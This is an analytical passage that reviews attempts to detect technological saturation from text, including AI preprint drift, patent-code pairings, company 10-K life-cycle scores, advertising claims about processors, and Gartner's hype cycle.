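*Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis* (Bin Ramli, 2026) applied the formula to AI in September 2026, using 20,000 preprints and 10,000 US patent records, mostly from 2016 to 2025. A small language model turned each abstract into 384 numbers, and a version of k-means sorted the abstracts into eight subjects. Bin Ramli split each subject at the end of 2021 and measured the drift between the two periods, taking values above 0.20 to indicate rapid change and values below 0.05 to indicate a mature field.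 The table also includes the results of two other tests, on computing power and on the timing of patents.

| Subject | Drift | p-value, papers predicting computing power | Patents' apparent lead over preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 0.332 | 0.81 | 4.5 years |
| AI systems | 0.234 | 0.76 | 5.5 years |
| Computer vision | 0.234 | 0.54 | 4.8 years |
| Foundational model design | 0.174 | 0.28 | 3.3 years |
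| Neural network layers | 0.138 | 0.45 | 8 years |
| Data engineering | 0.031 | 0.14 | 4 years |
| Devices and hardware | 0.015 | 0.68 | 7.8 years |
| Statistical machine learning | 0.012 | 0.33 | 2.5 years |

The figure for language models reflects a real change. Up to 2021 the characteristic phrases were about models such as BERT, which researchers trained to fill in missing words and then adapted to each task. Later phrases included "instruction tuning" and "prompt engineering". The ranking also held with 6, 10 or 12 clusters instead of 8, with language subjects still drifting by more than 0.20 and hardware by less than 0.05.

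Hardware is the easiest of the "mature" labels to check, because manufacturers publish the performance of their chips. Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2016, the P100, could perform about 21 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers. The H100 of 2022 could perform about 990 trillion, a 47-fold gain in six years. That is a k of about 0.64 in the formula of Magee's group, level with optical telecommunications, the fastest of their 30 technologies. Part of the gain came from larger chips that use more electricity, but calculations per watt still rose about twentyfold. The drift method therefore labelled hardware "mature" while it was improving about as fast as any technology on record.

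The mistake probably comes from the texts themselves. Bin Ramli took preprints from seven categories covering AI, robotics and statistics, none of them devoted to hardware, so most of the hardware texts are likely to be patents. Patent lawyers write in set formulas, such as "a device comprising a processor and a memory", which stay the same however fast the processor is. *Translation Readiness Index* (2026) supports this reading. It compares papers with and without a matching patent, and finds words such as "device", "chip", "sensor" and "antenna" more often in the papers with patents. The words that define the hardware cluster may therefore reflect a style of writing more than a stage of development. The patents may also include devices unrelated to AI, since Bin Ramli lists only filing date and text length as filters.

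A more basic problem is that improvement often appears as a larger number in an otherwise unchanged sentence. A language model is likely to give nearly the same vector to an abstract that reports 20 trillion calculations a second and one that reports 1,000 trillion, because both are about the same subject. Drift reflects new subjects, and a technology that gets steadily better at the same job produces few of them.

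The study does not link its cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.20 to measured performance. Because it splits the data only once, each subject has one drift value for the whole decade, which could not show when a slowdown began even if the measure worked.

### Papers and computing power

Bin Ramli also tested whether a surge of papers comes before a surge in the computing power that companies use to train AI models. The computing data come from a database by the research group Epoch AI, in which training runs grow from about 10¹⁶ calculations to more than 10²⁷ between 2016 and 2026. The range begins with small models, and much of the increase came from buying more chips. The method, a Granger test, forecasts the growth of the largest training run from its own growth in the previous two quarters, then adds the growth in papers over the same quarters and checks whether the forecast improves by more than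 chance would explain.

The results were not statistically significant for any of the eight subjects. The p-values ranged from 0.14 for data engineering to 0.81 for language models, compared with the usual threshold of 0.05. Bin Ramli concludes that text has to be combined with information on investment and hardware.

This is a good reason not to forecast computing power from paper counts, but the test could easily have missed a real connection. Ten years contain only about 40 quarters, and the size of the largest training run jumps whenever a single company finishes a big one. Companies order chips and build data centres well over six months ahead, so any link between research and spending probably takes longer to appear than the two quarters the test covered. The paper counts also come from a sample of 20,000 papers, which may not rise and fall with the literature as a whole.

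### Why patents seem to come first

In the last column of the table, patents appear to run ahead of preprints in every subject, by 2.5 to 8 years. Most people would expect the reverse, given how quickly AI researchers post their work. The gap was much smaller for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google first filed for a patent on it in May 2017, about three weeks before its researchers posted the paper.

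Bin Ramli estimated the lead by shifting the quarterly patent counts against the quarterly preprint counts to find where the two matched best. The result depends heavily on where each series peaks, and the sample distorts both peaks. Preprint counts jump in 2026 because of how the source database updated its index. The patents stop in 2025, and filings from the last year or two are scarce because of the usual publication delay. If sampled patents peak in 2018 and sampled preprints in 2026, the method will report that patents lead by eight years, regardless of who had the ideas first.

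Bin Ramli also tried shifts of up to 40 quarters, which is too long for series that cover little more than 40 quarters. At a shift of 32, only about ten quarters of the two series overlap, so a few busy quarters can produce the best match. The patents and preprints also form two separate groups in the map of vectors, so a subject's patents may have little to do with its preprints. Bin Ramli limits the finding to "this specific streaming sample", and it is a poor basis for a theory of innovation.

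### New pairings of patent codes

Official patent classifications are a more controlled vocabulary than ordinary prose. When examiners first assign a particular pair of codes to a patent, they mark a new combination of technical areas. In *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (October 2026), Yousef, Ye and Cheng followed 201,710 such pairs in US patents from 2002 to 2022 and counted how many later patents used each pair over 20 years.

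They trained a neural network to compress these growth curves, then grouped the curves by shape. About 69 per cent of pairings kept growing for most of the period, 28 per cent levelled off partway, and 3 per cent levelled off almost at once. They then tried to predict a pairing's group from seven features of its first year, such as the number of early patents and how closely related the two codes were.

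They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a random pairing from a given group a higher score for that group than a random pairing from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The seven features reached an average AUC of 0.914 over the three groups. A model that used only the year in which the pairing first appeared reached 0.874, and it assigned slightly more pairings to the right group, 86.9 per cent against 86.8. The 0.914 is therefore less impressive as a forecast of which technologies will stall than it looks.

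The year a pairing first appeared is so informative partly because the data end in 2022. Suppose inventors use one pairing ten times a year from 2003 and another ten times a year from 2018. By 2022 the first has 200 uses, and it took ten years to reach half of them. The second has 50 uses and took two and a half years to reach half of them. It then appears to stop for the rest of its 20-year window because the data don't cover those years. Inventors use both at the same rate, but the second looks like a technology that saturated early. Nearly 80 per cent of the pairings in the early-plateau group first appeared in 2013 or later, and Yousef and colleagues warn against interpreting a similar group elsewhere in their study as saturation.

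To remove this effect, they repeated the analysis on 179,459 pairings that had all had ten full years. The seven features scored 0.661 and the year alone scored 0.621. They attribute most of the drop to the shorter window, in which the groups are harder to tell apart, and they think the year still helps because what people patented changed. That seems fair, but the forecast is only moderately better than guessing. The study also includes only pairings that inventors reused at least 20 times, so it omits combinations that failed early, for which a prediction of growth would have been a false alarm.

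The newest AI terms have the same problem. Any term from the past two or three years has a short record, and with a method designed for long records, the end of the data can look like the end of growth.

### Signals before a first combination

A new pairing of classification codes is visible only once a patent carries both, but the language around the two codes may grow more similar long beforehand. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on 1.3 million European patents. The researchers trained a language model to treat the codes as words, which gives each code a separate vector in every patent that carries it, based on the surrounding text. To compare two codes, they took all pairs of the codes' vectors and averaged the similarities of the closest 1 per cent.

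The texts around patent codes that first appeared together in 2023 were already more alike in 2006 than the texts around random pairs of codes, and the similarity rose steadily until 2023. No single inventor could have noticed this, because the signal comes from thousands of patents that never mention both technologies together.

The researchers used similarity measured in patents from 2019 to 2023 to predict which codes would combine for the first time in 2024. They counted only pairs that appeared together more often than chance would produce. The AUC was between 0.936 and 0.940, depending on how strict this threshold was. A general language model about 25 times larger, adapted to patents, reached at most 0.856. The test patents came out after the models' training data ended, so that data could not have included the answers.

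New combinations are extremely rare, however, so even a method with a high score can produce mostly false alarms. In an earlier test by Fenoaltea and colleagues, about 1,000 of 20 million possible pairs counted as real innovations. A cut-off that caught 80 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest would be consistent with an AUC of about 0.94, but it would produce only 800 correct predictions among about two million alarms. The ranking could still help a research manager narrow down where to look.

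The 17 years are not an advance warning either. Similar language shows that two technologies are related, and related technologies often combine eventually, but a signal that is present for 17 years gives little idea of when. The study also looked only at new combinations. The method could be used to check whether a technology that is running out of related neighbours also stops improving, but there seems to be no published test of that.

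### Emergence is easier to detect than saturation

All these methods look for new signals, such as a new word, a new pair of codes or a burst of papers. As with publication counts, a levelling-off is harder to detect. Signals can also become rare for reasons other than saturation, including a settled standard, a change of name or an out-of-date database.

Even emergence has been difficult to detect in AI. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (Ghaemmaghami, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2022) scored terms in 4,992 AI papers from 2010 to 2019. A term scored highly if it was rare at first, grew quickly, attracted many authors and organisations, and drew citations and patents. Convolutional neural networks ranked first, a sensible result for that decade. The top 14 also included "health care" and random forests, a method from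 2001. They did not include the transformer, although it was introduced in 2017 and the study used one to extract terms from the papers. The score favours terms that have had time to collect citations and patents, so it suits established technologies.

The strongest forecasts of growth used publication records without analysing wording. Klavans and colleagues used citations to sort tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities. They then predicted which communities would increase their share of all papers by more than 8 per cent a year over three years. Their formula combined the time since a community's share had peaked, the age of its papers, a recent shift towards citing newer work, and its presence in leading journals. In computing, 172 of 3,261 communities grew this fast after 2014. The forecasts identified 65 per cent of them, and 43 per cent of the communities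 predicted to grow this fast did so. This performance was well above the standard from storm forecasting, which the forecasts met in six of nine broad fields.

*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* later applied the same method to 55,975 communities and forecast extreme growth in 3 to 4 per cent of them. Because nearly every field of science gets a forecast of no extreme growth, that forecast can't serve as a sign of saturation.

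Klavans and colleagues admit they have "no indicators" for when a community is about to mature or decline, because earlier research concentrated on emergence and growth. They suggest looking at who leaves a community and how old the newcomers are. In their data, communities long past their peak rarely grew exceptionally. Of the 13,150 communities whose share of papers had peaked more than five years before 2013, only 4 did so in the next three years, compared with 967 of the 5,397 at their peak in 2013.

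That is a strong regularity about activity saturation, but researchers often leave a community because something better has appeared in a related field. After physicists found a practical way to make graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, many researchers working on carbon nanotubes and related materials switched to it, and some of the old communities shrank. A similar shift happened in AI. Ghaemmaghami and colleagues' list of emerging terms includes recurrent neural networks, which processed text one word at a time and which transformers soon replaced in most work on language. An analyst who followed only the papers on recurrent networks would have seen interest fade while language models were improving quickly.

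## Product descriptions and company reports

If this year's model is much faster than last year's, the advertisement will probably mention speed, but if it is hardly faster, the seller has to give customers another reason to buy it, such as a lower price or a nicer case. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must also tell investors every year what they sell and what it costs them. A change of emphasis across many such texts could show that a technology is maturing, even if no single seller admits it.

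### From better products to cheaper ones

The reasoning goes back to a model that William Abernathy and James Utterback published in 1978. Utterback describes its three phases in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. In a new industry, companies compete on what the product can do. Nobody knows yet which features buyers will want, so designs vary widely and change often, and skilled workers make small batches with general-purpose tools. Eventually one design wins most of the market, as the sealed cooling unit did in home refrigerators. Companies then have a reason to buy specialised machinery, and the big changes move from the product to the way they make it. In the last phase, rival products are nearly identical, companies compete on price, and even small changes are expensive because so much machinery depends on the existing design.

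If Abernathy and Utterback's model is right, texts about a young product should focus on new functions, and texts about an old one on costs. Abernathy and Utterback presented much of the model as hypotheses, however. A technology can also have a settled design without being saturated. Utterback (1993) quotes Ralph Gomory and Roland Schmitt's observation that, once engineers had the transistor, gradual refinement took memory chips from one bit to a million in 20 years, which works out to a doubling every year.

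Competition on price is also an ambiguous sign of saturation. A solar industry that competes only on price may be improving very quickly in capacity per dollar.

### Counting makers in a trade directory

Before computers could analyse commercial texts, economists were already using them to date product life cycles. They relied on *Thomas' Register of American Manufacturers*, a directory that lists companies under the products they make. Gort and Konakayama (1978), in *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation*, summarise the five phases that Michael Gort and Steven Klepper had found in a project that compiled the histories of 46 products. At first the original makers have no competitors. Then other companies enter rapidly, until the number of makers stops growing. After that more companies leave than enter, and the number finally settles at a lower level. Gort and Klepper explained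 this pattern by arguing that outsiders hold much of the useful knowledge about a new product, while the experience of established makers matters more later.

Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, extended the histories to 1991 and compared 33 products, including antibiotics, outboard motors and video recorders. For 25 of them, the number of makers rose and then fell as expected. Gort and Klepper had found that patenting increased from stage to stage, but Agarwal's longer yearly series showed that patenting also declined eventually, most clearly for technical products.

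For 11 of the 20 technical products, patents peaked only after the number of makers had begun to fall. Adding a product's age at each peak to the year it went on sale gives approximate dates:

| Product | On sale from | Most makers | Most patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | 1955 | 1966 | 1988 |
| Cathode ray tubes | 1935 | 1961 | 1973 |
| Styrene (a raw material for plastics) | 1938 | 1982 | 1973 |
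| Jet engines | 1948 | 1966 | 1963 |
| Photocopiers | 1940 | 1966 | No peak by 1991 |

Agarwal suggests two reasons why patents might peak late. Competition may become fiercer as companies drop out, or inventors may have used up the main ideas and be patenting many small refinements. If the second reason is correct, a rise in patents would be a sign that a technology is approaching saturation, contrary to what most patent studies assume.

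A peak in the number of makers or patents does not show when performance levelled off. Both numbers had peaked for jet engines by the mid-1960s, but Gomory and Schmitt, writing more than twenty years later, credited gradual improvement with doubling an engine's thrust per unit of weight in two decades.

Agarwal's closest measure of performance is price, which was available for 17 products. After inflation, the average product's price fell by nearly 10 per cent in its first year, but by less than 1 per cent a year three decades later. Agarwal infers that productivity gains shrink as a product ages. However, as Agarwal acknowledges, the price series do not account for quality, and a video recorder of 1991 was far better than the first ones. Prices can therefore level off while the technology is still improving.

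### Scoring a company's annual report

In *Product Life Cycles in Corporate Finance*, Hoberg and Maksimovic (2019) turned Abernathy and Utterback's model into a score that a computer can calculate for thousands of companies. They used the 10-K, the annual report that companies listed in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies must explain important product development and discuss their results, including costs, so most reports contain some text on each stage of the model.

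Hoberg and Maksimovic first set aside every paragraph that mentions "research and development" or "capital expenditure". They wanted to use the score to predict those two kinds of spending, and leaving the paragraphs in could have built the answer into the question. They then searched the remaining paragraphs for combinations of words:

| Stage | The paragraph must contain | A sentence that would count | Average share |
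|---|---|---|---|
| Product innovation | "Product" or "service", and a word such as "launch", "new" or "expand" | We will launch two products next year. | 24.2 per cent |
| Process innovation | "Cost" or "expense", and a word such as "labor", "freight" or "equipment" | Freight costs rose sharply. | 41.7 per cent |
| Maturity | "Product" or "service", and a word such as "existing", "customers" or "provide", but no word such as "new", "cost" or "obsolete" | We provide services to hospitals. | 27.4 per cent |
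| Decline | "Product", "service", "inventory" or "operations", and a word such as "obsolete" or "discontinued" | We discontinued our oldest product. | 6.7 per cent |

Suppose a report has 120 matches for product innovation, 60 for process innovation, 20 for maturity and none for decline. Dividing each by the total of 200 gives a score of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0). A company with (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) would be further along the life cycle, though it still has some new products. Because companies usually sell several products, the four-part score is more realistic than a single label.

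The averages in the table come from 68,899 yearly observations of non-financial companies between 1998 and 2017. Scores usually change little from one year to the next.

To check the scores, Hoberg and Maksimovic tested whether companies move through the stages in the expected order as they age. Across companies, the correlation between age and maturity share was almost exactly zero. But when they followed each company over time, the expected pattern appeared. The shares for product and process innovation fell with age, and those for maturity and decline rose.

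The process share fell about nine times as steeply as the product share, although the theory puts product innovation first. The drop in the product share was only borderline significant. Hoberg and Maksimovic think that companies do much of their product innovation before they go public and start filing 10-Ks.

They also used the length of the business description in a company's 10-K as a rough measure of how many products it sells. The description tended to grow in the year after a high product-innovation score and to shrink after a high decline score, while research spending did not predict its growth. This check is useful, but it compares one feature of a 10-K with another.

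The scores are best at explaining how companies invest. Economists often predict investment from Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets, on the theory that companies should invest more when the stock market values their assets highly. Hoberg and Maksimovic found that the response to Q depends on a company's stage. When Q rises, companies with many new products spend more on research, while mature ones spend less on research and buy other companies instead. Declining companies tend to sell parts of themselves unless their Q recovers.

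In Hoberg and Maksimovic's yearly comparisons, Tobin's Q explained at most about 2 per cent of the differences in companies' spending on plant and equipment. A model that included product life-cycle stages explained roughly 10 per cent early in the period and 20 per cent by the end. In the published version, Hoberg and Maksimovic (2022) report that accounting for the stages can change the estimated response of investment to Q by as much as 400 per cent from traditional estimates.

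None of this measures a technology's performance. The score describes a company's mix of products, so a company that makes both inkjet printers and 3-D printers gets a single score for the two. The word lists can also give false signs of decline. Many companies warn investors that rapid technological change could make their products obsolete. These warnings count towards decline, although the companies with most reason to give them are in fields that are improving fast. The sale of a healthy division also counts towards decline, because "discontinued operations" is a standard accounting term for a business that a company has sold or closed.

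The economy also affects the scores. In the 2001 recession, companies in the product-innovation stage were 8.2 percentage points more likely to shift towards decline than in the three years before. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, similar companies became 7.9 points more likely to shift towards maturity. Hoberg and Maksimovic reasonably conclude that recessions push companies through the life cycle faster. Many internet companies abandoned their products in 2001, but the technology behind them was far from its limits, so an analyst who used the scores to detect saturation would have wrongly concluded that it was saturated.

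How much companies disclose also changes as they mature. Chen, Hoberg and Maksimovic (2020), in *Life Cycles of Firm Disclosures*, found that companies with many new products black out more of their filings, write less readable reports and rely more on trade secrets than on patents. Mature companies are more open, and the researchers argue that this is partly because they want to attract partners and takeover targets. A company may therefore file more patents as it matures because it has less to hide, which might help explain why patents peaked so late in Agarwal's data.

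Hoberg and Maksimovic have made the yearly scores for 1997 to 2019 public. Someone could average them over the companies in one industry and compare the result with the industry's performance record, but no one seems to have published this comparison.

### Following a technology by name

To follow technologies instead of companies, an analyst needs a list of technology names. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, compiled one from about three million US patents. They extracted two-word phrases, dropped any in use before 1970, and kept those that appeared in heavily cited patents. The list still included phrases that don't name technologies, such as "greenhouse gases" and "performance metrics". To remove these, the researchers looked up each phrase on Wikipedia and kept it only if its page had headings typical of a technology, such as "applications"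 or "types".

They dated a technology's emergence to the first year in which it had 100 patents, weighted by citations, and after which its patenting grew by at least 10 per cent a year for five years. This left 1,286 technologies, including the barcode reader, the mobile phone and machine learning, which they dated to 1994. The rule only works in hindsight because it depends on growth over the following five years.

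Kalyani and colleagues then searched for these names in job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and in 321,373 earnings calls, the quarterly conferences in which executives answer investors' questions. About 51 million advertisements mentioned at least one of the technologies. The technologies discussed most in earnings calls were also mentioned most in the advertisements.

The job advertisements show how a technology becomes routine. In the year a technology emerges, about 57 per cent of the jobs that mention it require a college degree, and 30 years later about 50 per cent do. The jobs also spread out from the few cities where inventors developed the technology, but they would take more than 50 years to become evenly spread. Kalyani and colleagues found signs that standardisation explains part of the change in skills, because less qualified workers can use a technology once it comes in a standard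 form. This fits Abernathy and Utterback's account of how products become standardised.

However, a drop of 0.23 percentage points a year is far too gradual to show when a technology plateaued, and technologies often become easier to use while they are still improving. For example, a warehouse worker doesn't need a degree to enter data on a touch screen, even if touch screens are still getting better.

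Counting mentions has another weakness, which Kalyani and colleagues call "obliteration by incorporation", a phrase from the sociologist Robert Merton. Employers stop mentioning a technology once everyone takes it for granted, as they have with electricity, so mentions can fall because a technology has failed or because it has succeeded completely. The researchers studied only fairly recent technologies for this reason, but an analyst looking for saturation is mostly interested in older ones.

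### Signs of maturity in product copy

Advertisements and product pages describe a technology more directly than a 10-K does, because each one covers a particular product. One supposed sign of maturity is that sellers stop explaining how a product works and only describe what it does for the buyer. The consultant Seth Grimes applied this test in InformationWeek's *Text Analytics Comes of Age*. After an hour-long presentation by Accelovation, which sold software for finding business opportunities in large text collections, he had no idea how the product worked. He took this as "a sure sign that the underlying technologies are stable and capable".

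The column's only evidence for the rule is this one presentation, and it includes a simpler explanation, that Accelovation was selling to business analysts rather than engineers. Grimes may have been right that the market was maturing, but computers have since become far better at analysing text, and today's language models use very different methods from Accelovation's.

Some sellers never explain how a product works. Apple launched the iPod in 2001 with the slogan "1,000 songs in your pocket", which describes the benefit but not the miniature hard disk that made it possible. Six years later the largest iPod had 32 times the storage, and Apple could have updated the slogan by changing only the number.

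Another possible sign of saturation is a shift towards claims about price, reliability and design, which follows from Abernathy and Utterback's last phase. Navis and Glynn (2010) found a related change in satellite radio. Once people had accepted it as a kind of product, companies put less effort into promoting the category and more into promoting what set them apart from each other. But the public can accept a product early in a technology's life, so this change in language shows that buyers understand the product, even though engineers may still be improving it.

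### New names for markets

Sellers also invent names for their markets, such as "supply chain management". If new names reflect new things to sell, they should become rare as a technology matures. Elizabeth Pontikes studied more than 400 such names in news releases by over 4,000 software companies between 1990 and 2002, and interviewed executives and investors.

Nikos-Rose reports in *Labeling Key to Success of Software Company Innovations, Research Suggests* that only one or two companies used three-quarters of the new software category names in the names' first two years. A count of new names would therefore mostly include proposals that nobody else had yet taken up. One executive said that "tag management" was not very innovative and described the name as a strategic choice. *Category innovation in the software industry* (Pontikes, 2022) argues that companies create new names for two reasons.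 Some actually combine products from different markets and want a name for the combination. Others find the existing category too vague to be much use to them.

Whether a product gets a new name may also depend on how narrowly existing terms are defined. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, quotes the example of "videoconferencing", a term so well defined that collaboration software did not fit it. The software might not have needed a new name if the old term had been looser.

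*Familiarity, Creativity, and the Adoption of Category Labels in Technology Industries* argues that how readily people adopt a category name depends partly on how familiar and how creative it is. A burst of new names can therefore come from marketing departments without any change in the technology.

No one seems to have published a test of any of these signs against measured performance. Such a test would need a large archive of old product copy, which is hard to assemble because sellers overwrite their web pages when a new model comes out.

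### When processors stopped getting faster clocks

Computer processors are a good example because one measure of their performance, clock speed, levelled off at a well-known date. Clock speed is the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, and computer advertisements displayed it prominently in the 1990s. Intel launched the Pentium 4 in November 2000 at up to 1.5 billion steps per second (1.5 gigahertz) and had reached 3.8 gigahertz by November 2004, a gain of about 26 per cent a year. Then the chips became too hot. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version in October 2004, and the Core 2 Duo, which replaced the Pentium 4 as its main desktop chip in 2006, ran at less than 3 gigahertz.

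An analyst who treated the disappearance of clock speeds from product names as a sign of saturation would have raised a false alarm in October 2001. AMD, Intel's main rival, dropped clock speeds from its product names that month, but Intel's fastest Pentium 4 later went from 2 to 3.8 gigahertz. AMD's chips did more work per clock cycle than Intel's, and buyers who compared clock speeds did not know this. AMD therefore named a 1.53-gigahertz chip the Athlon XP 1800+ to suggest a fairer comparison.

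Intel also removed clock speeds from its product names in 2004, a few months before it cancelled the 4-gigahertz chip. Treating that change as a sign of saturation would have been correct for clock speed, but would have given little advance warning. Intel also had a commercial reason for the change, because its efficient laptop chips ran at lower clock speeds and looked slow beside the Pentium 4.

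Processors as a whole kept improving. Intel advertised the Core 2 Duo as about 40 per cent faster than its previous best chip, despite a lower clock speed, because it did more work per clock cycle. The advertising also stressed the chip's low power use. An analyst who took a shift from speed to efficiency as a sign of maturity would have been wrong in this case.

Sellers can hide a slowdown by choosing what to compare a new product with. If a product gets 10 per cent faster each year, its maker can truthfully advertise that it is 46 per cent faster than the model of four years ago. If the yearly gain then falls to 5 per cent and stays there for eight years, the maker can advertise a larger gain, 48 per cent, by comparing the new model with the one from eight years ago. Makers of AI models can choose their comparisons in the same way.

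In October 2023, Apple said that the fastest cores of its new M3 chip were up to 30 per cent faster than those of the M1 from November 2020, or about 9 per cent a year. It also advertised new laptops as up to 11 times as fast as its fastest older laptop with an Intel processor. Both figures can be true because the second compares a top-end chip with a much older design on a task that suits the new chip. A program that collected the largest claim from each announcement would mostly record which old model the seller had chosen for comparison.

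A more careful program could extract the claimed gain and the older model's name, look up that model's launch date and calculate the gain per year. A growing gap between the launch dates of a new product and the one its maker compares it with might also be a useful warning sign. But sellers pick the most flattering task, write "up to" before the number, and can leave out the comparison when the gain is embarrassing. An analyst who has the products' names and dates can usually find independent speed tests of them too, which are a better record of whether progress has slowed.

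## Press coverage, expert discussion and the hype cycle

Journalists, investors and users also write about technologies, and most of them have less reason than a manufacturer to hide a disappointing year. Discourse analysis is the study of how these groups talk about a technology. Some researchers read a limited set of texts closely, while others compute statistics from thousands. If people argued about what a technology was while it changed quickly, and stopped once it matured, an analyst could judge its stage by whether they were still arguing.

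### Talk about devices, services and concepts

*Patterns of Discourse for Digital Technologies in the Era of Incremental Change* (Gal, Berente and Chasin, 2015) sorts digital technologies by how abstract they are. Discussion of devices, the least abstract group, settled fairly quickly, but discussion of concepts, the most abstract, never fully did, and people kept disputing what they meant. Services fell between the two, with some aspects of the discussion settling while others kept changing.

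*Technology Lifecycles and Digital Technologies* (2022), a journal paper by the same researchers, makes a fuller comparison. It analyses the Wikipedia articles on ten digital technologies, five closely tied to physical objects and five mostly not. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so a researcher can see when a description changed. The paper compares the volume, volatility and diversity of the discussion in the two groups. They looked alike in the first era of the life cycle and diverged in the next two, when discussion of the nonmaterial technologies stayed elevated for longer. This is a weaker claim than the earlier one that talk about concepts never settles.

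Whether people agree on what a technology is doesn't reliably show whether it is still improving. People have argued for years about what counts as a "smart city", and they could go on arguing even if traffic sensors never improved. The meaning of "USB memory stick" has been clear since shortly after the first ones went on sale in 2000, but those held 8 megabytes, and by 2013 Kingston was selling one that held a terabyte, more than 100,000 times as much.

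Each group has only five technologies, so one unusual case could change the result. The number of active Wikipedia editors also peaked around 2007, so an article may have been edited less because fewer people were editing Wikipedia at all. This affects the date at which a single technology seems to settle more than a comparison between groups. An analyst could reduce the problem by comparing a concept only with other concepts, but would need many more than five to know what is normal for a concept.

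### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known model of how talk about a technology develops is the hype cycle, which the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. Gartner draws separate charts for many fields, all with the same five phases, which the page for its *Hype Cycle for Natural Language and Unstructured Content Technologies, 2025* describes.

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Innovation Trigger | A breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking |
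| Peak of Inflated Expectations | More people use the product, but there is still more hype than proof |
| Trough of Disillusionment | Early adopters report poor performance and low returns |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Early adopters see benefits, and others learn how to adapt the technology |
| Plateau of Productivity | The technology goes mainstream |

The vertical axis of Gartner's hype cycle measures expectations, not performance. The horizontal axis is time, and Gartner estimates that a technology often takes three to five years to pass through all five phases, though some drop out. The word "plateau" can mislead anyone looking for saturation, because here it means that ordinary buyers have started to benefit. A technology can reach this plateau before most of its improvement has happened.

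Gartner's analysts use judgement rather than a formula to place each technology on the curve, drawing on surveys and conversations with suppliers and clients. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) placed generative AI past the peak. The analyst Arun Chandrasekaran explained that businesses were turning from excitement about the underlying models to uses that would earn a return. He was describing what businesses were paying attention to, which is compatible with either fast or slow progress in the models.

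The hype cycle has its odd shape because it combines two curves. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* describes one as the S-curve of performance. The other is excitement that rises and then fades. The table gives invented scores for both, first for a technology that keeps becoming more useful and then for one that stalls in its third year.

| Year | Excitement | Usefulness, if it keeps growing | Total | Usefulness, if it stalls | Total |
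|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 40 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

In the third year, fading excitement alone has pulled both totals down from 70 to a trough of 40, although both technologies have become twice as useful. Nobody could tell from the totals which one was about to stall.

*The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, by the business-computing writer Howard Fosdick, plots a technology's usefulness to computing departments separately from the publicity it receives. Fosdick proposed measuring publicity by the number of trade-press articles, the frequency of conferences, the number of analysts discussing the technology, and how much sellers' advertisements used its vocabulary. A text-mining program could count most of these today. The technology writer David Gerard considers Gartner's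 hype cycle a garbled version of Fosdick's chart, and notes that Fosdick admitted he had no numbers behind the idea.

### How many technologies follow the curve

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared Gartner's placements of three of these technologies (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it) with the numbers of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base its charts on an explicit mathematical model.

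Six years later, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and again found inconsistencies. They suggested that researchers instead look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary life-cycle models. The two papers share an author and use the same 46 technologies and three examples, so the second adds little independent evidence.

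*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) found that the pattern of hype varied a lot between internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. Järvenpää and colleagues counted news coverage of blue LEDs and found a pause but no trough.

The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's general chart of emerging technologies in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Some entries on the first chart, such as "emergent computing", had vanished from public discussion. Speech recognition seemed nearly finished in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

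The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and a trough of despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover. If both figures are right and describe the same technologies, then out of every 100, about 50 enter the trough, 30 stay there and 20 recover, while the other 50 never enter it. Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a bust, according to The Economist.

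An analyst who wrote off every technology in the trough would therefore be wrong roughly 40% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because a technology can disappear from Gartner's charts without failing. *Worth Reading* (2020), a post on a computer networking blog, lists among Mullany's conclusions that some technologies "make progress when nobody is looking".

Gartner's hype cycle charts can also omit a technology's earlier stages. Gerard points out that smartphones appeared on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2006 without ever having been shown at the peak. This may be partly because Gartner publishes many specialised charts, and smartphones could have been at the peak on one of those. But it means that following one chart over the years doesn't give a reliable history of a technology.

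### A guide to expectations

Gartner sells the hype cycle as a guide to timing investments to suit a client's appetite for risk, not as a measure of technical progress. A company that can afford failures might adopt early, while a more cautious one would wait for evidence on costs and benefits. A chart of expectations could help with this even if it did not reflect performance, because a buyer who knows that everyone is excited can expect high prices and exaggerated promises.

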